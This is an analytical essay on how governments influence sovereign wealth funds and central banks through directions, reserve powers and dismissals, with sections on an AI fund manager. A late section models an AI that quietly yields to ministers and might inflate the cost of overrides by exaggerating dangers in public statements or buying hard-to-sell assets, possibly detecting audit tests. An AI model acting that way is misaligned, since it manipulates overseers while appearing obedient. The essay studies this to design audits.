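The public may also be willing to accept lower returns in exchange for economic development. *2025 Sovereign Impact Report* (Johnson, 2025) describes funds, especially in Africa and Asia, that try both to earn a profit and to develop the national economy. A fair assessment of these funds would count the jobs and industries they create as well as the money they give up. Borrelli's check on employment does part of this, but most of these studies measure only financial results.

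Some restrictions aim to change how companies behave, and they may do so slightly. *Anti-ESG Policy Spillovers* (Sun, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studied state laws against using environmental, social and governance (ESG) criteria in investing. Companies more exposed to pension funds under these laws later scored worse on those criteria, by about 3 percent of a standard deviation. A mandate could state how much return the government will give up for such an aim, which would help outsiders tell a deliberate policy from a favour.

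### What carries over to an AI manager

A capable AI manager could largely solve the problem of inexperienced elected boards. It would help less with officials, because their poor results don't come from ignorance. If a minister can still vote on each purchase or write purchases into the system's instructions, a better manager will carry out political favours more competently.

The economy-wide fund would probably be more exposed to political influence than Norway's fund, because factories and data centres are more like the private equity investments in the American study. They have no daily market price, so it is harder to show that the fund overpaid for one as a favour.

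These studies mostly measure what happens when politicians help choose investments, and offer little evidence about politicians who can only stop or replace a manager. The closest comparison may be with sovereign funds that rely mainly on outside managers, whom a government can usually dismiss. In Bernstein and colleagues' sample, those funds made only 8 percent of their deals at home, compared with 37 percent for other funds, and the industries they chose held their value better. But a government that wants a broad foreign portfolio may be more likely to hire outside managers in the first place.

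Some evidence also suggests that politicians are better at choosing people than investments. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Rauh and colleagues found that politicians do better when they select members of the public for pension boards. Andonov and colleagues found that appointed members of the public tended to avoid the worst investments.

Outside scrutiny may help too. Zhang's *SEC Investigations of Public Pensions* found that state pension funds' returns tended to improve when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, investigated them. The regulator can punish misconduct, but it doesn't choose a fund's investments. Some of the improvement could be a natural recovery if the regulator tends to investigate funds after unusually bad years.

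None of this shows that a power to replace the manager is safe. A minister can threaten to dismiss a manager who won't buy the shipbuilder's shares, and researchers who only count politicians on boards would miss it. An AI manager might be harder to threaten, but the minister could replace it with a version more willing to buy.

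## Fund laws, the Santiago Principles and ministerial directions

A minister can pressure a fund manager without voting on any investment, so much depends on how the rules separate a fund's manager from its owner. The closest thing to an international standard is the Santiago Principles, 24 voluntary practices that 26 sovereign wealth funds agreed on in October 2008, when several rich countries were growing wary of foreign states buying their companies. In *Implementing the Santiago Principles*, Schena and Collins describe the code as a way to keep markets open by reassuring these countries that the funds had financial motives.

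The code was therefore a promise to foreign governments more than to a fund's own citizens. That description fits less well now, because by 2023 half of the 38 members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, which maintains the code, had strategic or development aims or invested at least partly at home.

Principle 6 calls for a clear division of roles, so that managers can work independently and answer for their results. Under Principle 7, the owner sets the objectives, appoints the governing body and oversees it. Under Principle 9, the managers carry out the strategy independently. Other principles call for a written accountability framework, an annual report, a yearly audit and a public explanation of how the managers are independent of the owner. Under Principle 19, a fund should seek the best return for the risk it takes and publicly state any other aims. A government that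 wants its fund to support local industry can therefore follow the code if it discloses that aim.

Members apply these principles in very different ways. According to IFSWF's *Trends in Transparency*, a review of members' reports from 2016, the prime minister chaired the board of Kazakhstan's fund, Samruk-Kazyna, and the government had to approve the fund's asset sales. The governing body of Azerbaijan's oil fund consisted of the prime minister and other cabinet members. Qatar's fund had no legal duty to disclose anything. All three belonged to the same forum as Norway-style funds such as New Zealand's.

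### What a self-assessment can show

Each member writes its own account of how it applies the principles. The forum has required this of applicants since 2014, and in 2016 it began asking existing members for a new account every three years. Schena compared 27 accounts from the 2022 round with the same funds' accounts from 2019. All 27 contained material updates, and nearly half had significant ones, such as new detail on risk management.

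This method can show that a fund explains itself better than it used to, but not whether a minister has called the chief executive to apply pressure, or whether the board would refuse if one did. A fund that gave in to such a call would have every reason not to disclose it.

Outside scores have similar limits. In July 2026 New Zealand's fund received a perfect score for the third year in a row from the research firm GlobalSWF, which rates 200 state-owned investors on 25 criteria, including their responsible investment policies (NZ Super Fund, *Global recognition for Guardians*, 2026). Three months earlier, a court had declared parts of the New Zealand fund's responsible investment policies unlawful because they were too vague to apply.

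### Principles written for people

Several of the Santiago Principles assume that people run the fund. Principle 8, for example, calls for a competent governing body. People's competence is usually judged by their careers, but an AI manager would need tests. Its results on past markets would be weak evidence, because it may have learned from its training data how the 2008 crash ended. It would be better to test it on invented crises and in a live trial with a small part of the fund. The fund would have to repeat the tests after each update, since a new version is in effect a new manager.

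Principle 13 calls for professional and ethical standards that everyone at the fund knows. These standards work partly because employees who break them can lose their jobs. For an AI, the fund would have to turn the standards into limits on which accounts the system can use and whom it can contact, with a log that outsiders can inspect. The AI owns no shares, but its developer might have a conflict of interest, especially if the fund owns shares in that developer or its rivals. Testers could look for bias by swapping the names of two companies and checking whether the AI's choice changes.

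Personal responsibility is the hardest to apply to an AI. Under the *New Zealand Superannuation and Retirement Income Act 2001*, the board's chair and the chief executive must certify each year whether the fund has followed its own policies. Fines or a ruined reputation would not reliably deter an AI, so a named person would still have to sign. The signature would give little assurance unless that person had staff who could check the AI's decisions without relying on its reports.

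Existing laws affect who could give an AI the job of managing a fund. The New Zealand Act lets the board appoint "persons" to invest parts of the fund, which suggests that the board would have to hire a firm that uses an AI rather than the AI itself. Australia's national fund, the Future Fund, must invest through outside managers unless ministers approve another method in writing. Its board would probably need the ministers' permission to run an AI manager in-house.

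### How a ministerial direction works

The Santiago Principles have no legal force, so a minister's power over a fund depends on the fund's own law. New Zealand and Australia both let ministers give their national fund written directions. New Zealand's rules are in section 64 of its 2001 Act, and Australia's are in the Future Fund Act 2006, as amended (Federal Register of Legislation, 2023). Both funds' boards are called the Guardians, but here the name refers only to New Zealand's.

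| Step | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the direction | The finance minister, after consulting the Guardians | The treasurer and finance minister, after sending the board a draft and considering its comments |
| What it may cover | The government's expectations of the fund's performance, including risk and return | How the board invests, including risk, return and the mix of assets |
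| What it may not do | Conflict with the duty to invest on a prudent, commercial basis | Require the board, directly or indirectly, to buy a particular asset or put money into a particular business or activity |
| Publication | The government printed the 2009 direction in its official gazette | Ministers put the direction before both houses of parliament, with any comments the board sent in time |
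| The fund's duty | To have regard to the direction | To take all reasonable steps to comply |
| Reporting | The Guardians tell the minister how they will have regard to it, and report on this every year | The board reports any failure to comply, and ministers can then order specific action |

The two laws rank returns and ministerial directions differently. In New Zealand the duty to invest prudently and commercially outranks any direction. Michael Cullen, the finance minister who introduced the law, said in Good Returns' *Cullen can give guardians directions* that the fund was not to be "an instrument of government policy beyond its basic mandate". In Australia the board must seek the highest long-term return, but a direction overrides that duty if the two conflict. When ministers write a direction, they only have to consider returns, along with any other matters they find relevant.

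Australia's main protection is therefore the ban on ministers picking investments. It would stop a minister from ordering the fund to rescue the failing shipbuilder, but probably not from ordering it to hold 30 percent of its money in Australian shares, because that is an instruction about the mix of assets. The ban was added later, as the contents list of the original 2006 Act in the Federal Register of Legislation has no such section.

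Australia's Parliament has little say in a ministerial direction. Ministers must wait at least 15 days for it to take effect, but neither house can disallow it, and it has no expiry date.

A ministerial direction in either country changes what the fund does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. Under both laws, a purchase stays valid even if the fund broke the rules by making it. This protects the people who trade with the fund, who can't be expected to check its mandate before every sale. But if an AI manager spent a billion dollars outside its limits, the seller could usually keep the money.

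### New Zealand's direction of 2009

In May 2009 the finance minister, Bill English, used section 64 to press the New Zealand Superannuation Fund, which saves for future public pensions, to invest more at home. The New Zealand Gazette's *Ministerial Direction Regarding the Government's Expectation* (2009) is very mild. English expected opportunities to raise the domestic share to be "appropriately identified and considered", subject to the duty to invest on a prudent, commercial basis.

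The direction contained no target, although press reports later said it did. *NZ Super Fund's investments in NZ drop despite ministerial directive* (Rotherham, 2016) described it as an order to eventually raise the domestic share to 40 percent. Anyone who relied on that description would conclude that the fund had defied the minister.

The Guardians answered within a month. They promised to actively consider domestic investments whose terms were consistent with their commercial duty, according to NZ Super Fund's *GNZS publish response to Ministerial directive on investing in New Zealand* (2009). They then reviewed the home market and found that they could invest more outside listed companies, according to NZ Super Fund's *Investing in New Zealand*.

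The domestic share fell anyway, from 21.3 percent in 2009 to 14.79 percent in 2016, or to 12.6 percent on another measure. By June 2025 it was 11 percent, or NZ$9.6 billion. The direction may still have had an effect, since the share might have fallen further without it, and the amount invested domestically can grow while its share falls if foreign investments grow faster. But although the Guardians did what English asked, he didn't get a larger domestic share, if that was what he wanted.

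Ministers have kept asking less formally, through a yearly letter of expectations. The New Zealand Government's *Minister of Finances Letter of Expectations 2024 25* encouraged the fund to look for "commercially attractive" domestic investments in infrastructure, housing and climate projects. Nicola Willis, the current finance minister, has increased the pressure, according to NBR's *Govt wants Super Fund to widen its NZ investment*.

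In NZ Super Fund's *Guardians Response to Minister of Finances Letter of Expectations 2026* (2026), the Guardians' chair, John Williamson, told Willis about a possible offshore wind farm and possible transport projects. In June, Williamson sent the progress report Willis had requested. NZ Super Fund's *Update* (2026), as the report is titled, described a long session with officials from the Treasury and two ministers' offices.

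These letters may influence the fund more than the 2009 direction did, because they come every year and require a reply. Regular meetings about particular projects also involve ministers more closely in individual investments than section 64 would. Because the correspondence is published, outsiders can at least see what the minister asked for.

### A correction by a court

In 2026 a court rather than a minister corrected the Guardians. The New Zealand Act requires them to avoid "prejudice to New Zealand's reputation as a responsible member of the world community", and to have written policies, standards and procedures for doing so. Three campaigners for Palestinian rights argued that the policies were too vague. They objected to the fund's shares in Airbnb, Booking, Expedia and Motorola Solutions, companies that a United Nations database had linked to Israeli settlements. The four holdings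 were worth about NZ$191 million, or 0.2 percent of the fund.

The policies used to be clearer. In 2021 the Guardians sold their shares in five Israeli banks after measuring the banks' conduct against the UN Global Compact, a set of principles that companies can sign. From 2022 they shortened their policies and removed the reference to the compact. They kept a test of "serious risk of material breach of standards of good corporate practice", but did not define good practice and listed 13 factors that they might consider.

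In *Nazzal v Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation*, Mount (2026) found six different thresholds for exclusion in the Guardians' letters and evidence, none of which appeared in the policies. One letter referred to how close a company was to the harmful activity, and another to a "severe breach" of human rights standards. The chief executive had written that the four companies did not meet the threshold, but in court the Guardians said they had made no decision about them.

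The judge ruled that a standard can leave room for judgement but must be intelligible, and that a procedure must make clear who decides, how, and on what criteria. Otherwise nobody could check whether the fund had followed its policies, and the yearly certificate would be meaningless. The court declared the relevant parts of the policies unlawful. It neither ordered the fund to sell shares nor dictated the wording of new policies.

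A court with this power would be hard to use for a political favour. It needs a complaint, judges the fund against a legal duty and gives its reasons in public. In this case, it also left investment decisions with the Guardians. The law's drafters had deliberately kept ministers out of this area. Mount quotes a 2001 report by officials warning that governments could "present political investment preferences as ethical directions".

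But the process was slow. The campaigners' organisation had been lobbying the fund since about 2020. The court heard the case in October 2025 and ruled in April 2026. The Guardians did not appeal, and in August 2026 they published new policies and said they would review the four companies, according to NZ Super Fund's *Guardians publishes updated Sustainable Investment policy documents* (2026). An AI manager buying bad loans could do a lot of damage in the ten months between the hearing and the new policies.

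Courts may also be unable to correct a purely financial mistake. The Guardians compared their case to an earlier one in which judges had refused to decide how well armed the air force should be, because the law gave them no standard to apply. Mount rejected the comparison because the Act set specific duties for the policies. A judge who had to decide whether a loan book was overvalued might find the comparison more convincing.

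The ruling would be hard for an AI manager to satisfy. A language model can give a plausible reason for keeping a share even when that reason played no part in the decision, and it can give a different reason the next day, much like the six thresholds. In *Vague investment policy, real legal risk*, the law firm Simpson Grierson advised public bodies to match each legal duty to the exact clause that carries it out. A fund run by an AI would also need tests to show that the system's choices follow the clause.

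### Australia's national priorities

In November 2024 the Australian treasurer, Jim Chalmers, and the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, gave the Future Fund a new mandate. The *Future Fund Investment Mandate Direction 2024* (Chalmers and Gallagher, 2024) kept the duty to maximise long-term returns and the target of 4 to 5 percent a year above inflation. It added a duty to "have regard to" three national priorities: clean energy, housing and infrastructure in Australia.

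The duty to maximise returns comes first. According to the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024), the priorities might lead the board to choose a housing project over a similar opportunity elsewhere. In *Future of the Future Fund*, Gallagher and Chalmers promised more investment in these areas, but "not at the expense of returns", and said the board had agreed to the changes.

The wording may be gentle because ministers can't legally require the board to invest in a particular activity. An order to invest in housing might break that rule, but an order to consider housing doesn't require any investment.

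Peter Costello, who introduced the fund's founding law and chaired its board until February 2024, objected at once. In his *Statement by Hon. Peter Costello 21/11/2024 Future Fund Mandate*, he pointed out that the board could already buy any energy or infrastructure project that met the return target. "You only change things to make them different," he wrote, arguing that the only purpose of the change must be to bring in projects that didn't meet the target.

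Costello overlooks a possible middle ground. A team with limited time doesn't look at every project, so telling it to look harder at housing might turn up good investments it would have missed. New Zealand's 2009 review had a similar result. The team could also use the priorities to choose between two projects with about the same expected return, which need not cost the fund much.

Costello's warning about later governments is harder to answer. He said the change would let them direct the fund to "their priorities according to the whim of the day". The rule that puts returns above the priorities is part of the mandate, so ministers could reverse that order with another direction, which parliament could not disallow. Ministers would still have to consult the board, publish its comments and avoid naming particular investments.

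The Future Fund's board gave a fairly strict reading to a phrase that ministers had left open. In its statement of intent, it said that investments in the priority areas would need "substantially the same risk-adjusted rate of return" as similar investments, which is closer to a test.

### What makes a direction bite

How tightly a duty binds a fund depends on its verb and on the rest of the rules. Australia's board must take all reasonable steps to comply with its mandate, which sounds much stronger than New Zealand's duty to have regard. But the mandate only requires the board to have regard to the priorities, so the stronger verb adds little. A numerical target leaves managers less discretion. In 2016 Ireland's strategic investment fund had to put 80 percent of its capital into sectors with a substantial effect on the economy, such as on jobs or exports, and its managers could hardly meet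 that requirement just by considering it.

The strength of the commercial limit depends on its place in the law. New Zealand's finance minister can't remove it without going to parliament, while Australian ministers can themselves lower the priority of returns. Even a firm limit depends on who judges what is commercial. A sympathetic board could approve a weak housing project by assuming that rents will rise quickly.

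Ministers can get a lot of what they want by choosing the board. In Australia, they appoint all seven members for terms of up to five years. Members need relevant expertise, but ministers can remove a member if satisfied that the member's performance has been "unsatisfactory for a significant period". A board member who reads the priorities too strictly might worry about reappointment, even if no minister mentions it.

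New Zealand makes it harder for a minister to pick a loyal board. The minister can recommend only people with investment expertise whom a nominating committee has put forward, and must consult the other parties in parliament first. But the minister also sets up the committee. In *Guardians Of New Zealand Superannuation Board Chair Reappointed* (2026), Willis announced that Williamson would stay on as chair for two more years, citing the need for stability around the election. The minister who asks the fund for more domestic investment also has a say in whether its chair stays, though nothing suggests that this reappointment was a reward.

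If the board can change how an AI manager treats housing, then a minister who controls the board's appointments can influence the AI too.

### Turning "have regard to" into a number

A human board can have regard to housing by discussing it, recording the discussion and then making the decision it would have made anyway. An AI that ranks thousands of investments needs something more definite. The simplest method is to give priority projects a bonus:

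score = r + w × p

Here r is the expected yearly risk-adjusted return in percent, and p is 1 for a priority project and 0 for any other. The weight w is the most return, in percentage points, that the fund will give up for the priority. Suppose w is 0.2, housing is the priority, and an office block is expected to return 7.0 percent. The fund would choose a housing project expected to return 6.9 percent over the office block, because it scores 7.1, but not one expected to return 6.7 percent, which scores 6.9.

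If w is zero, the priority matters only when two returns are exactly equal, which almost never happens when a computer calculates them to several decimal places. Any higher weight will sometimes cost the fund money. The Australian promise of more investment at no expense seems possible with human managers partly because they estimate returns too roughly to tell 6.9 from 7.0.

The other meaning of the phrase, to look harder for such projects, also mostly no longer applies, because an AI that already examines every available project has no overlooked ones to find.

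The fund could use a test like the Future Fund's instead of a bonus, and accept a housing project if its expected return is close enough to that of similar investments. Someone would have to define "close enough". If the fund moved A$23 billion, a tenth of its assets in 2024, into projects that returned 0.25 percentage points less a year, it would earn about A$58 million less annually.

Somebody also has to define "similar". If the AI compares affordable flats only with other affordable flats, an average project will always pass, even if all affordable flats are poor investments. If it compares them with all investments of equal risk, few might pass. Ministers could therefore change the outcome by redefining "similar", without changing the mandate or the required return.

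A series of swaps can each pass the test and still add up to a loss above the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.2 points, and the fund swaps offices that return 7.0 percent for ordinary flats that return 6.8. It later swaps those for affordable flats that return 6.6 and serve the priority better. Both swaps pass, but the fund has given up 0.4 points. To prevent this, the AI would have to compare each new project with the best alternative outside the priority areas, rather than with what the fund already owns.

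A language model could read the mandate, consider each project and write down its reasons, as a board would, without needing a formula. But its choices would still imply a weight that nobody had chosen and that might change with the next version of the model. Testers could estimate this weight by offering the model many pairs of invented projects, identical except that one is housing and has a lower return, and finding how much lower the return must be before the model stops choosing housing.

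The AI's decisions would be easier to audit than a human board's. If the fund saved the model and all the data it used, an auditor could rerun a year's decisions without the priority and see which purchases changed and how much expected return the fund gave up. New Zealand's Guardians have to report each year on how they have had regard to a direction, but they can't repeat their decisions without it to see what it changed.

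Whoever sets the weight would have more power than the ministers who wrote the Australian mandate, because the board decided how much those ministers' words should count. If ministers could set the weight, they could raise it from 0.2 to 2 before an election, and the AI would move the money without the resistance a board might offer. The law could let the board set the weight, up to a legal maximum, and require it to publish every change before the AI applies it.

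## Reserve powers over central banks and why they go unused

In Canada, Australia and Britain, the government can order the central bank to follow a monetary policy that the bank has rejected. This is a reserve power, an override meant for exceptional cases and not expected to be used. No government in these three countries is known to have used one. Secret use is unlikely because all three laws require the government to put its order before parliament.

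### The Coyne affair

Canada created its reserve power after a fight over who controlled interest rates. In the late 1950s the Bank of Canada kept rates higher and less steady than American ones while the economy struggled. The government blamed the bank's governor, James Coyne, who blamed the government's deficits. After more than two years without giving a speech, Coyne gave 14 between November 1959 and June 1961.

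The law didn't say whether the government or the Bank of Canada had final authority. As Siklos (2008) recounts in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, finance minister Donald Fleming said in 1961 that the government had "no power over the Bank of Canada". Five years earlier, in opposition, he had said that the government could not escape responsibility for what the bank did.

Because the government couldn't order lower rates, it tried to get rid of Coyne. The bank's directors had raised his pension from $12,000 to $25,000, which gave ministers an excuse. In June 1961 the government introduced a one-sentence bill that declared the governor's office vacant. The Conservatives quickly passed it in the House of Commons, but the opposition Liberals controlled the Senate. The Senate concluded that Coyne had not broken the law and refused to approve the bill. Coyne resigned in July with his name cleared.

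Formally, the bank's directors chose its governor, subject to the government's approval. But two of them answered "We haven't been told that yet" when Coyne asked whom they would appoint in his place.

Coyne agreed that the government should be supreme in economic policy, and that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out its wishes should resign. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, insisted that the law give the government a formal power to direct the bank, and parliament added one in 1967. The power also protected the bank, because a minister who chose not to use it could no longer claim to have no say in interest rates.

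### Canada's directive

Section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* requires the finance minister and the governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree about monetary policy, the minister may, after consulting the governor and getting the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive. The directive must be "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period", and the bank must comply. The government must publish it immediately in the official gazette and put it before parliament within 15 days, or soon after parliament returns if it isn't sitting.

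The requirement for specific terms stops a minister from demanding "easier money" and later blaming the bank for how it interpreted the phrase. Because each directive has a time limit, the government has to renew it publicly to continue the policy. But the Act sets no maximum period, doesn't restrict directives to emergencies and doesn't require parliament to approve them.

Siklos gives the clearer law much of the credit for the calmer dispute in the 1990s between another governor, John Crow, and the incoming finance minister, Paul Martin. He also credits the central bank's better communication, so the episode is only modest evidence that the directive power helped.

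### Australia's override

Section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* sets out a longer procedure for when the government and a board of the central bank disagree about whether a policy is to the greatest advantage of the Australian people. The treasurer and the board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement on the dispute. The treasurer can then ask the governor-general, who acts on ministers' advice, to make an order setting the policy.

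The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy and will itself take any action the policy makes necessary. If the government orders lower interest rates, for instance, it might have to cut spending to contain inflation. The board must carry out the order while it remains in force. Within 15 sitting days, the treasurer must put before each house of parliament the order and statements from the government and the board on their disagreement.

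A treasurer who used this power would find it hard to blame the bank for the results, and the public could read the bank's objections in its own words. But the order takes effect before parliament sees it, and 15 sitting days can span months. The order also needs no end date, unlike a Canadian directive.

In 2023 a government-commissioned review recommended repealing the power, while former governors and a former treasurer defended it. Supporters of repeal argue that the power casts some doubt on every decision the bank makes, even if nobody uses it, and that parliament could still pass a law in a crisis. Opponents argue that a new law might take too long or fail in the Senate, and some people think elected officials should always have the last word on a policy that affects every household.

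The press reported a plan to keep the power but limit it to emergencies. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024*, which parliament passed in November 2024, contains no such limit. It repealed only the first subsection of section 11 and put duties to keep the government informed in a new section. The Act's numbering skips item 2 and Part 2, which suggests that lawmakers removed other provisions from the bill.

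The same Act created a separate board for monetary policy and gave its members "complete discretion" and freedom from direction by anyone, including the government. But this clause applies "subject to this Act", so the override in section 11 still prevails. The board must carry out an order made under that section, even though its members are free to vote as they like.

### Britain's emergency test

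Britain limits its power to direct monetary policy to emergencies. The *Bank of England Act 1998* removed monetary policy from the Treasury's general power, dating from 1946, to direct the central bank. Section 19 allows the Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor, to direct monetary policy by order if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. Both houses of parliament must approve the order within 28 days.

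The Treasury itself decides whether circumstances are extreme, so the main restraint is having to defend that claim before both houses. The order can also make consequential changes to the rules for the committee that sets interest rates, so overriding one policy could alter how the bank makes later ones, at least while the order lasts.

### A price on overriding

*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) explains why these powers might make a difference even if nobody uses them. In its model, the government can dismiss a strict central banker, like the one in Rogoff's work, but only by accepting some loss. The banker knows this and gives way when a shock is extreme, so the government doesn't have to act.

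A simple model applies to any override. Suppose the manager's ideal policy is 0, the minister's is m, and the minister's loss from an actual policy x is (x − m)². The minister can override the manager and set the policy to m, but the resulting embarrassment, market turmoil and lost votes amount to a loss of 4. Overriding is therefore worthwhile only if x is more than 2 away from m, so the manager can prevent an override by staying within 2 of m.

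| Minister's ideal | Manager's choice | Minister's loss | Minister's loss with no override power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| 10 | 8 | 4 | 100 |

The minister does not override the manager in any row. But when the minister wants 5, the manager moves the policy from 0 to 3, because otherwise the minister would override the manager and set it at 5. A historian who counted overrides would find none and might conclude that the manager was fully independent.

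The larger the penalty a minister incurs for overriding the manager, the more independent the manager is. With no penalty, the manager would have to choose 5 when the minister wanted 5. With a penalty of 9, the manager could choose 2, and with a penalty of 25, the manager could choose 0. Lohmann favours a penalty between the extremes, so that the banker can ignore small disagreements but has to respond to a catastrophe. The Australian procedure raises the penalty by making the government publish the board's objections and accept responsibility.

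A minister might want 5 because of a deep recession or because of an approaching election, and if the penalty for an override is 4, the manager moves to 3 in both cases. An emergency test could help separate them. Suppose the penalty were 4 in a real emergency but 36 at other times, because legislators would punish a false claim. A minister who wanted 5 before an election would then get nothing, because an override would be worthwhile only if the policy were more than 6 away from what the minister wanted. A minister who wanted 10 in a war would still get 8. This works only if legislators can recognise an emergency and are willing to vote against their own government.

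Overrides can still happen if somebody miscalculates. A manager who thinks the minister would accept a gap of up to 4 to avoid an override, when the limit is 1, will choose 3 when the minister wants 5, and the minister will step in. A manager might also prefer being overruled in public to giving way quietly, as Coyne might have if the government had been able to overrule him.

A power may go unused because the two sides rarely disagree by much, because the drawbacks of using it are too great, or because the bank gives way. It is hard to tell which from the outside. Siklos tried to settle a related question, whether Coyne's policy had been too strict. He collected 21 versions of Canada's national accounts from the 1950s and early 1960s, because later revisions had changed the figures Coyne would have seen. He then estimated how the bank's interest rates had responded to inflation and output.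 Policy looked too tight for about two quarters, after which the bank reversed course, and Siklos judged the case against Coyne "not proven". A governor who gave way quietly would be even harder to identify, because historians would have no public quarrel to investigate.

### Whether an AI would give way unseen

Suppose an AI manager calculates that its fund should hold 10 percent of its money at home, and the minister wants 15 percent. With the same costs as before, measured in percentage points, the manager can avoid an override by choosing 13 percent. It has reason to do this even if it doesn't fear dismissal or want to please the minister. If it wants the best final portfolio and expects an override to produce 15 percent, 13 is the better choice because it is closer to 10.

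A central bank governor has to guess how much the minister will tolerate before overriding the bank, and sometimes guesses wrong. An AI fund manager that had read every speech, letter and opinion poll might judge this more precisely and stay just within the limit each time. Overrides would then become even rarer, and so would the published statements through which the public learns of a disagreement.

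Not every AI would behave this way. Developers could judge an AI on the quality of its recommendation, assuming the fund will carry it out, instead of on the final portfolio. The AI would then have no reason to consider the minister's reaction. It would recommend 10 percent and leave the minister to overrule it openly. But an AI trained on the decisions of human boards that had often given way might also give way, even without predicting the minister's reaction.

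Giving way is compatible with corrigibility, since the AI isn't resisting anyone. But in the model, the AI has a reason to raise the cost of an override. If the cost rose from 4 to 9, the AI could choose 12 percent instead of 13. It might exaggerate the dangers of an override when it drafts the board's public statement, or prefer assets that would be expensive to sell. Overseers could easily miss this, because the AI would still obey every order.

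Auditors could look for hidden yielding by running a saved copy of the AI on the same decision many times, varying only what the minister wants. In this example, an AI that was avoiding overrides would choose 10 percent until the minister wanted 12, then raise its choice by one point for each further point the minister wanted. They could then tell the copy that parliament had repealed the override power. If its choice fell from 13 percent to 10, the threat of an override was probably the cause. If it stayed at 13, the AI might have learned to defer to ministers in general.

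The AI might also have learned something useful from the minister. A speech in favour of domestic investment might reveal a coming tax cut that would make such investment more profitable. To check for this, auditors could give the AI the same news from a research institute, which has no power over the fund, and see whether it still changed its choice.

Deleting the minister's letters from the AI's data would be a weaker test, because the AI might have learned the minister's views in training. It might also detect that an invented case is a test and behave differently. Small changes to real past decisions would probably look more natural than cases written from scratch, but auditors couldn't be sure that the AI hadn't detected the test.

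### Dismissal in the United States

The US president has no legal power to set interest rates but can put pressure on the Federal Reserve, the central bank, by threatening to dismiss its officials. The seven members of its Board of Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 President Trump tried to fire one of them, Lisa Cook, the first such attempt in the bank's 111-year history. The head of the federal housing finance agency had accused her of claiming two homes as her main residence on mortgage documents in 2021, before she joined the bank. Cook denies fraud and says Trump wants to force the bank to lower borrowing costs.

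On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Cook could stay in office while the courts considered her case. The government had argued that courts could not review the president's reasons for removing her, or that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was enough. The majority rejected both arguments. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that if any alleged misstep could justify removal, every governor would keep that in mind when speaking and voting. This is close to Lohmann's argument that a threat of dismissal can change a vote even if nobody loses their job.

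The court ruled more narrowly that Trump had not given Cook proper notice of the evidence or a chance to respond. It said "cause" must meet a substantial threshold, but didn't decide whether the mortgage accusations met it.

On the same day, the court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not bar the president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection, without cause. This overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The exception for the Federal Reserve rests on a tradition of independent central banking that goes back to the first national banks. Talking Points Memo reported that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter* but dissented in *Cook*,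 saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

A new US sovereign wealth fund would have no such tradition, so courts might strike down a law protecting its board from dismissal. They might instead uphold it, because the passage from *Slaughter* that Barrett quoted concerns agencies that carry out a mandate against private parties, and a fund that only buys and sells investments may not be one.

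Trump has kept trying to remove Cook. In October he set up a committee to investigate her, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other people he chose for senior posts. In November Cook refused to attend the committee's hearing, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The hearing is set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing'* (2026). A hearing before the president's own appointees gives Cook little protection by itself, but it delays any removal and produces a record that courts can examine.

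Dismissing Cook would change only one vote on interest rates, whereas a Canadian directive would change the whole policy. But the directive would last for a stated period, and the government would have to defend it. Cook's term runs until 2038, so a replacement could influence policy for many years. Her dismissal would also give the other governors reason to worry about their own jobs. The president would not have to take responsibility for any interest rate, because the official reason for the dismissal would concern a mortgage.

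The Coyne affair suggests that a government with no legal way to overrule a central bank may try to dismiss its head instead. An override power might make dismissal less tempting, but a determined government could use both. Australia combines its override with protection against dismissal. The governor holds office "subject to good behaviour", and the treasurer can remove outside members of the monetary policy board for misbehaviour, incapacity or specific failings such as bankruptcy, but not for how they vote.

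A minister could use a similar pretext to replace an AI fund manager, citing a real but minor fault to install a version that is also more willing to buy the failing shipbuilder's shares. A rule like the one in *Cook* would require the minister to publish evidence of the fault and let the board respond before the change. The board could run both versions on the same past decisions. If they also disagreed about the shipbuilder, a case the fault didn't affect, the minister would have to explain why. If the fault was dangerous, the board could stop the old version in the meantime.

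## Overriding one decision or changing the mandate

A minister who wants an AI manager to buy the failing shipbuilder's shares could overrule its one decision not to buy them, or change the mandate so that the AI makes the purchase itself. Neither requires replacing the AI. People who want to correct a real mistake have the same two options.

| What people correct | What the overseer must know | Speed | Visibility | Use for a favour |
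|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trade or shareholder vote | What the AI missed about this company | Minutes to days | Low among thousands of trades | Easy, since one company gains |
| A standing position, such as a refusal to own a company | How the company has behaved over years | Months | High if the fund publishes a list | Fairly easy, for the same reason |
| The mandate | What the fund is for and how whole markets behave | Usually months or years | High if parliament votes on it | Harder, unless the rule fits one firm |
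| The manager | Whether the fault lies with the manager or the mandate | Quick to dismiss, slow to replace well | High for a person, low for a software update | Indirect, through a more willing successor |

An overseer can improve on a single purchase only by judging that company better than the AI does, which gets harder as the AI gets better. Setting the mandate, however, involves deciding how much risk a country should take for a higher return. That depends partly on what its citizens want, and a more capable AI has no special authority on what they want.

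It is also harder for a minister to do favours through a general rule. If the fund puts more money into shares, thousands of companies split the benefit, so each has little reason to reward the minister. But a minister can draft a general rule to fit one firm, such as a duty to support "shipyards with more than 5,000 workers" if only one shipyard is that large. To expose this, the government could run each draft rule on the fund's data and publish a list of the companies that would gain or lose.

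### When checking every decision does harm

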